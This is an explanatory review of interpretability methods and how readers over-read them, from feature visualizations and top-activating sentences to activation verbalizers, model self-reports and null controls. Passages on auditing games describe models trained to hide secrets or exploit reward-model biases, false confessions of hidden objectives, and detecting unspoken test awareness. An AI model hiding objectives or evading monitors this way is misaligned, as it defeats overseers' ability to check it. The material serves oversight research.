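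For each layer, they measured how similar the pattern of activity for a visualization was to the pattern for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of airplanes or pizzas. It rose only in the last third.

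The mismatch continued past the earliest layers into layers that researchers describe as responding to textures and parts of objects. This is more worrying than a low score in the earliest layers alone, since a synthetic cat can have unusual colors and edges and still show the right parts. The visualization activates the final unit largely by a different route than natural images do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form ideas about a network, not to confirm them. The test covered one method and one network, and a method that passed it could still be unreliable for other reasons. People who control a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading.

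### Larger and newer vision models

GoogLeNet is small and old. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine models to test whether units in better models are easier to understand. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The main analysis used 76,000 answers about 767 units.

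None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People got about 80% right for every model when they had photographs as references. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model, though they worked better for a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input.

The most important result for over-reading came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They kept the references the same but chose slightly less extreme new photographs. The strongly activating one now came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost every other image. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The harder test would have been unfair if the most activating images were a separate group with its own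 cause, but the researchers checked and found that activation tapered off smoothly. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. People had learned what the most extreme images had in common, but little about how the unit responds to the images it usually receives.

The ranking of models in this study is less secure. It put ResNet-50 ahead of a newer transformer, 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues used the same two networks for their null control in 2026, and guessing by elimination was easier with ResNet-50. After subtracting the control scores, the transformer is ahead, by about 27 points to 23.

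For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photograph task. They showed people a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heat maps of where it was active in each. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The analysis covered 377 people and six models. Two of the models had learned from labeled images, and the other four were newer general-purpose models.

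| | Older model, same size | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks (50 is chance) | 86 | 71 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.433 |
| Confidence | 3.61 | 3.68 |

All four newer models did worse than the older model of the same size. DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a good example of an interpretable model, got the highest confidence ratings of the six models but came last on both clicks and agreement. Average confidence hardly varied between models (from 3.38 to 3.68), so DINOv2's lead means little. People were about equally confident whether or not they could predict where a feature was active. Unlike Borowski's participants, they rated their confidence in a description, and it is easy to come up with a plausible description for almost any nine pictures.

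The study scored clicks against a heat map, which is itself an explanation that may be wrong. This weakness is hard to avoid, but a second method of making the heat maps gave broadly the same ranking of models.

### Top-activating sentences in language models

With language models, researchers usually look for real sentences that activate a unit strongly. This avoids the problem of constraints adding shapes, but the results depend on where the sentences come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets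 and briefcases. Most readers who saw only one of these lists would have thought they knew what the neuron did.

To measure how common this was, the researchers asked annotators whether at least three sentences in a set of ten shared a pattern. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer), or sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know which kind they were looking at, and two of them judged every set. The last column of the table is the average rate for a single annotator, calculated from the study's counts.

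| Ten sentences from | Both found a pattern | One annotator, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 80% | 84% |
| A random direction | 82% | 91% |
| A random draw | 14% | 33% |

In a third of the judgments about random sentences, annotators reported a pattern, which is a false alarm if the pattern is supposed to show what a neuron does. Liu's volunteers saw faces in random blobs at a similar rate, though this is probably a coincidence. Some of the random sets did share a topic, because all ten sentences came from the same collection. But individual imagination also played a part, as one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

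The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody has a reason to think that an arbitrary mixture of neurons stands for a single concept. Yet its top sentences looked meaningful as often as a neuron's did. The annotators were mostly not imagining these patterns, which on average covered nearly seven of the ten sentences. They were right about the sentences, and a reader would go wrong only by concluding that the neuron or the mixture stands for what the sentences share. (In vision models the picture is a bit better. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons.)

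### How selection creates a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two causes. First, BERT produces similar activity for sentences with similar meanings, so if one question about a song strongly activates a neuron, other questions about songs probably will too. Second, each collection of texts covers such a narrow part of what people write that a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activity which collection a sentence came from. A neuron's top ten sentences from one collection therefore tend to come from a cluster of similar sentences, and a different collection has different clusters.

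An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, 200 are questions about songs. A neuron's activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 for the song questions and 0 for the other sentences, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Song questions are only 0.2% of the collection, but on average they will make up nearly all of the ten sentences with the highest activations, because hardly any other sentence gets above 4.6. A reader would reasonably label the neuron "questions about songs".

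About 2,440 sentences have an activation above 2, which is still high for this neuron. Only about 170 of them (7%) are song questions, even though the label fits almost all of the top ten. If another collection had no song questions but had 200 sentences about battles, also with an average activation of 3, the same procedure would give the label "battles", which would look just as convincing.

The same problem appeared when Zimmermann and colleagues moved from the most extreme photographs to the 99th percentile. Showing more of the top examples wouldn't solve it, since the eleventh through fiftieth sentences would mostly be song questions too. A few odd sentences don't fully explain the illusion either, because it remained when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of sentences from the Quora collection, which had filled 48% of the places in the top tens.

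Some of BERT's neurons do have a consistent relationship with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of neurons and common words. In 1.9% of the pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily rarer as activation increased, in all four of their collections. They found these relationships by looking at the whole range of activation, and they doubt that a reader could find them from the top ten examples.

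BERT is old, and researchers now mostly study SAE features, which are meant to be cleaner than neurons, but the selection of examples is still a problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the text collection, or just drawing a new random sample of activating examples, could almost completely change which features scored as most interpretable.

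A feature's response can also depend on the language of a text, even when the meaning is the same. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features of Google's Gemma 3 model whose labels, written by another model from top-activating examples, described a topic or meaning. Karne chose features active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features failed to respond to a Serbian translation up to four times as often as to an English rewording. They also failed to respond to Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet up to 1.35 times as often as to the identical words in the Latin alphabet. Karne acknowledges that the fourfold figure is an upper bound, because choosing features that respond to English and Russian favors those languages, a problem that the comparison between alphabets doesn't have.

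Karne imagines an auditor who relies on a feature labeled "deception" to monitor a model. If the label was based on mostly English examples, it could describe all of them correctly, and the feature could still fail to respond to the same deception in Serbian.

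## Studies of explanations written in words

When people read an explanation written in sentences, they fill in links that the text leaves out, as they do with any other text. Someone who reads "The plumber came this morning. The tap has stopped dripping." will conclude that the plumber fixed the tap, although neither sentence mentions a repair. Human writers rely on this habit, leaving out links that readers can supply and mostly including sentences that matter to the point. A language model's reasoning text appears to follow the same conventions, and even includes remarks like "Wait, that's an aha moment I can flag here", from the model DeepSeek-R1. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, suspected that readers apply the rules of ordinary discourse to such text and so supply links that the model's computation does not contain.

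### Which sentences a model depends on

To find the real links, the researchers took a model's reasoning text up to a certain sentence, the target. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the target depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, target t depends on sentence c if

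M(question, sentences before t) ≠ M(question, sentences before t, without c)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≠ means a difference in meaning. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and they left out the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

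The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B as they worked on 15 grade-school math problems that both could solve easily. The researchers wrote 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which affected a target sentence. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions and could earn a bonus for high scores. As a hint, they saw how the target sentence would begin if the correct sentence were missing.

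In one question, the model is calculating how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and these are the four options:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the length of a sprint |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
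| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The answer is C, although B looks right because only B contains the 60 meters. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no difference, probably because the model could still find the length of a sprint in the problem.

Participants chose the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a four-option test, that corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.15. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a science background nor frequent use of AI nor confidence in one's own performance predicted the score. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not help.

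But the participants often agreed with each other. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them picked the same sentence, which would practically never happen if they were choosing at random. The sentence they agreed on was right on only 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%, but no number of correct answers out of 25 makes 42%.) The most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions. Levy and colleagues call this consensus a shared illusion. The term is a little strong, since the most popular answer was right more often than the average participant. Still, a reviewer who treated a colleague's agreement as confirmation would have been wrong more often than right.

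Scores also depended on which model had written the text. People answered 37.8% of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, the latter below chance. Following a plausible but mistaken interpretation can produce scores reliably below chance, which guessing does not. There were only about 25 questions per model, so much of the difference could come from a few questions on which nearly everyone chose the same wrong sentence.

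### Whether deletion is a fair test

The sprint question shows one weakness of the method. If a fact appears in both the problem and the reasoning text, deleting only one copy doesn't change the model's answer, so the test finds that neither copy matters, even though the model needs the fact. Someone who picks B is therefore marked wrong, despite correctly seeing that the model needs the length of a sprint.

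The test may also pick up changes that don't mean much. Without C, the model might have mentioned the 60 meters one sentence later and arrived at the same total. Levy and colleagues compared only the next sentence, and only once for each deletion. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a later study that also deletes and edits text, filtered out unstable behavior, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording, on the grounds that nobody could be expected to predict such effects. Levy and colleagues didn't filter their questions this way, so the best achievable score is unknown and could be well below 100%. They also didn't include a comparison with reasoning written by people, which readers might find just as hard.

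Participants did, however, know what the test was. The instructions asked which sentence's removal would make the AI write a different target, and the hint showed what would replace it. The wrong options were randomly selected from sentences that had no effect. A reviewer who writes "the model did this because it had noticed that" is also making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which is the kind of claim participants got wrong.

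The study is good evidence against trusting a reader's own account of how the sentences in a reasoning text connect, but much weaker evidence against relying on what the text explicitly says. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, a reviewer can act on that without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. The study also didn't measure how sure people were of each answer, so we don't know how firmly they believed in the wrong links they gave.

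### Descriptions of a model's activations

Activation verbalizers can also describe things that a model has not written down in its reasoning text. There are two main kinds.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At an early layer, software adds an activation from the studied model, v, to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, h, after scaling the two to the same length:

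new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle then writes its answer, a task it learns from about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, it answers questions about instructions the studied model had received, answers yes/no questions about a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activation. Researchers hope it will then also be right about things nobody can look up. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when confidence is low because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

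The second kind, the natural-language autoencoder, needs no question. Anthropic's verbalizer, in which a second copy of the model rebuilds the activation, is of this kind. The technical paper on that system, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measures success as

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations / variance of the real ones)

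The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The paper's autoencoders reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

In their descriptions, claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. One description of a passage about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentions. Claims repeated at neighboring words were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving little weight to any single specific claim.

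This advice is sensible but hard to follow. A reader who finds that the theme is right has some reason to believe the rest, including claims about what the model suspects or intends. Those are usually the claims an overseer cares about, and there is no text to check them against. The paper's analysis of false claims covers only claims about the input.

Asking a question adds a further risk. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained invented an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. They found such inventions harder to detect than an autoencoder's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. Simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. An auditor who asks whether a model is hiding something is like the experimenters who told volunteers to look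 for faces in noise, except that the auditor's suggestion affects the explanation as well as its reader.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to find the cause of such an error. Suppose the original text is about an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner, and the verbalizer gives a different name when asked who hosted it. Nobody can tell whether it failed to read the name from the activation or read it and lost it while composing the answer. The paper's system first reconstructs the text, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. This system invented fewer details in the paper's case studies, but its best version still scored only 0.64 out of 1 on questions about details.

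### Better scores with less reliable claims

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's models were trained, although more training might have been expected to reduce it, because deleting true claims from a description hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the original text. Unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as the reconstruction score improved. An index combining the two had correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 with the score in the three models.

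They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one open model's example, the text gives the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identifies the topic as someone's real name, but a single excerpt from it calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell and his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

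The same descriptions contain plenty of usable information. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The high rates of unsupported claims probably exaggerate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because the rates measure agreement with the text rather than with the activation. An activation can include a guess about what comes next, and a correct description of that guess would count as unsupported. But a reader cannot tell which of the unsupported claims correctly describe such a guess.

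Training tolerates so much invention for the reason Šekrst and Geld gave: a wrong description can still identify an activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the specific claims contribute by replacing them with false alternatives one at a time:

importance of a claim = score with the claim − score with the false alternative

Of 1,517 specific claims from one released autoencoder, only about 2% made a detectable difference to its score. This is a lower bound, since the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it recovered a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist. A good score is therefore little reason to believe any particular detail in an explanation.

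Dingeto found that in small artificial models, the two copies developed private codes, in which a false phrase helped the second copy because it had learned what the first copy used the phrase for. An independently trained reconstructor could not use these phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their much larger autoencoders and found little sign of them, since rewording a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. Private codes are therefore a possible failure, but the evidence for them in real systems is weak so far.

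Lek and colleagues used a different training signal, rewarding descriptions for helping to recover an activation from a noisy copy of itself. For one of the open models, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with about the same amount of useful information.

The best case for these tools comes from comparing many descriptions rather than relying on one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points from each of its responses and flagged a response if the description of any point mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions used as a control, they flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of real tests, including seven sets in which the model never voiced a suspicion. More realistic versions of the tests produced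 the same number of flags or fewer. The researchers do not treat the rates as estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested. In one set, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. But a difference in flag rates between test sessions and ordinary ones is much harder to over-read than one striking sentence.

### Asking the model about itself

An auditor can also ask a model whether it has a hidden objective. We take a person's confession seriously because confessing usually harms the person who confesses, but a language model's "yes" may not mean the same thing.

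In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes/no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that many researchers build on in experiments on hidden behavior. Although nobody had planted a hidden objective in this version, it gave four false confessions. It said that it had a hidden objective, a goal not meant for users to know about, a hidden goal related to how it is evaluated, and an objective to do whatever gets high ratings from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The text lists a fifth confession, about concealing its motivations, that is missing from the paper's table of answers.

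The model's false alarm rate was higher than four out of 22, because some of the questions were harmless, such as whether it was trained to assist users. Of the 21 questions in the table, 15 were about something the model did not have, and it gave false alarms on four of those (27%). It also answered inconsistently, saying yes to having "a hidden objective" and no to having "a secret objective".

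The researchers put the same questions to a version of the model that did have the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. Eleven of the questions described that objective correctly. The version with the objective said yes to three of them, and the ordinary version said yes to four, so a confession on these questions was no evidence of the objective. The version with the objective also said that it secretly wanted to take over the world, a goal it was not trained to have. Cooney and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.3 70B is poor at reporting on itself. Deliberate concealment could also explain why the version with the objective didn't say yes to the other eight questions, but not why the ordinary version confessed falsely.

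Newer models make far fewer false confessions. On questions about four other planted behaviors, Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two recent Qwen models. Three other open models made no false confessions on 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests. A "yes" from a newer model is therefore more informative. These low rates are not a reason to trust a "no", because a model that always answered "no" would also make no false confessions.

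### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulatability tests an explanation by the predictions it supports, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds right. Finding enough realistic cases is difficult. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that collects them automatically, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior. The investigator then edits the prompt, runs the model another 30 times on each edited version, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

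One case concerns a short piece of code with a function called randomNum, whose inputs are named max and min. When the inputs are 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model about what the code did.

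The team used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying. After the team removed vague, unstable and confounded cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. The investigator also wrote an explanation of each behavior, but the team did not use these explanations as correct answers, since many compelling ones were probably partly wrong.

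The predictors in this study were AI agents, not people. Each agent read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a written label for each feature. The agents could not run the edit themselves. The table shows the chance that an agent rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

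| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The team also found no benefit with a second model (Qwen3-8B), more tool calls or better instructions.

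The tools did affect the agents' answers. Descriptions from the language autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more reluctant to say that an edit mattered, but no better at telling which edits did. It correctly recognized 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while its criterion (c) rose from about 0.02 to 0.27.

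In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing the setting stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that the default, which it could see in the prompt, didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer, but it gave that up for the coherent story they suggested.

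The descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behavior in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Another language model searched the descriptions for hints of a causal link, without being told which claims were true. It found at least one hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, where the edit made no difference. The hints carried a little information, but almost all of it was already available from the conversation.

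These capable agents had plenty of descriptions but gained nothing from them on this task, so a person who feels better informed after reading the descriptions should want some proof. The result doesn't measure how much people over-read, since a human auditor might be more skeptical than the agents or more impressed by a vivid description.

The task itself is also limited, because anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result. Auditors need these tools most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and the tools might do better there. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the checkable questions is still a bad sign for the others, which seems reasonable. The tools might also help auditors think of explanations they would not have considered. But when Karvonen's team gave older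 Claude models descriptions of four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an autoencoder, the models usually came up with the same explanation within three guesses, without seeing any activations.

### Auditing games

These tools look much better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to keep a secret and then see whether an auditor can find it. *Activation Oracles* used several such models. Some helped users guess a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another task, the oracle had to find an instruction that the model had decoded from its prompt and was concealing. It scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Simpler methods that used no activations, such as having the model complete the words "The secret is", did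 better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a harder game, using a model that Marks and colleagues created in 2025. The model was trained on invented research documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an agent had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited what it had learned about errors in reward models. Agents with a language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them.

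The autoencoder did not, however, significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It offered no advantage when agents could search only the early training documents, because a search for "reward model" led almost straight to the invented research. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favored tools that read activations.

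Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the difference between these games and their own test. Training a model to have one narrow secret tends to leave traces of that secret in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. An auditor can therefore look for concepts unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in it. With naturally occurring behavior, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many things that are not the cause. A tool that lists the concepts in a model's activations can therefore help find a trained secret but be useless for identifying which part of a prompt caused a behavior.

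We don't know which of the two a real hidden objective would resemble. *Activation Oracles* cautions that its secret-keeping models had much narrower training than real systems receive, so a goal acquired in ordinary training might leave fainter traces. The games also can't measure false alarms, because every model in them had a secret and an auditor who always suspected one would have been right every time.

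## Tests of explanation methods where there is nothing to find

Researchers can check an explanation method for false alarms with a null control, which means running the method on a system in which they know there is nothing to find. This tests the software as well as the reader, whereas the noise-only images in the experiments on faces and letters tested only the reader. If the method's output looks much the same for this system as for a real one, the output is little evidence about the real one.

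Neural networks are well suited to these tests, because anyone with access to a network can replace its learned weights with random numbers and get a network of the same design that has learned nothing. Brain researchers can't do this with a brain, so they have had to devise other tests.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. A common analysis, which compares activity during the photographs with activity during rest, found an 81-cubic-millimeter cluster of apparently active spots in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column.

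The error came from the number of tests. The analysis treats each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, separately. At the threshold the team used, a voxel with no real activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as active. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so

expected false alarms = 130,000 × 0.001 = 130

The analysis also ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels, but neighboring voxels have similar noise, so false alarms tend to come in clumps. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which such a rule found clusters in pure noise almost every time. When they corrected for the number of tests, the salmon's apparent activity disappeared, even with an error limit five times as lenient as usual.

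Every major analysis package already offered such corrections. In the five journals the team checked for 2008, about 71% of 490 papers had used one, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blog post, credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

The dead salmon could not have been thinking about people, so the colored patch had to be an error. The same patch in a living volunteer would have looked like a real finding.

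### Saliency maps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the same kind of test on saliency maps. They took Inception v3, a trained image classifier, and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each layer, they drew new maps for the same photographs. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained smaller networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining what the properly trained network learned about images and labels.

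| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient map, Grad-CAM | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the weights became random |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as failures.

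The last row of the table matters most for human readers. In an Integrated Gradients map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But a numerical comparison that took account of signs showed almost no relationship with the original map as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the pictures would probably miss a difference between the two networks that a computer could easily detect.

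The bird stays visible because these methods multiply each slope by something close to the pixel's brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels have a brightness of 0, so the product is 0 whatever the slope. Even random slopes therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit.

Edges survive for another reason. Many image classifiers slide small filters across the picture. In a plain region a filter responds the same way everywhere, so the slopes there are all alike. At an edge the response changes, so the edge shows up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that several saliency methods produced pictures strikingly similar to those from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. An edge detector run on the husky photograph would outline the dog, and the reviewer could easily take this as a sign that the model looks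 at the dog.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures made the test unfair. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may reasonably highlight it, as a trained network's should. Similar maps therefore don't show that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task, because the random network's map covered both objects while the trained network's covered only the espresso.

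*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) finds that both passing and failing the test can be misleading. Uninformative maps can easily get a high score, because the test measures how much maps change when the network's layers are randomized. A method that drew new random dots each time would do very well. Strongly active parts of the network will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomized, so a good method's map should change only partly.

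A pass is therefore poor evidence that a map is faithful, and a failure may be partly due to the picture rather than the method. Either cause is a problem for reviewers, because most photographs they look at have one main object in the middle, more like the digit than the espresso or the baboon. For those, a guided backpropagation map of a trained network can look the same as a map of a network that has learned nothing.

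### Labels for features of a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and versions of them with random weights, which cannot predict text. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, and others had random embeddings too.

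They trained SAEs on the activity at various layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature from examples that activated it. Llama then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

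In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower, as they had in an earlier test by other researchers on a single-layer model. The gap narrowed as models grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these scores on large models.

The team also included a control with even less structure. It kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random embedding every time the word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation in the network. Scores fell close to chance, which shows that the scoring method does not rate every explanation highly and that the random networks must have contained some real regularity.

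Most of that regularity was simple. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer. Features of trained networks became less tied to particular words in the later layers, as would be expected if they represented something more abstract. The standard score didn't reflect this effect of training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, and they cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more from trained models than from random ones.

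### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the test by keeping the trained language model and making the SAE partly random. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is. Its decoder stores one direction per feature and adds the directions up to rebuild the model's activity. One version had a decoder fixed at random values, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the decoder started at random values and could move only a limited distance from them.

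The third version did best. The table compares partly random SAEs with fully trained ones on standard measures, mostly using Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Share of variation in the activity rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Recognizing a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

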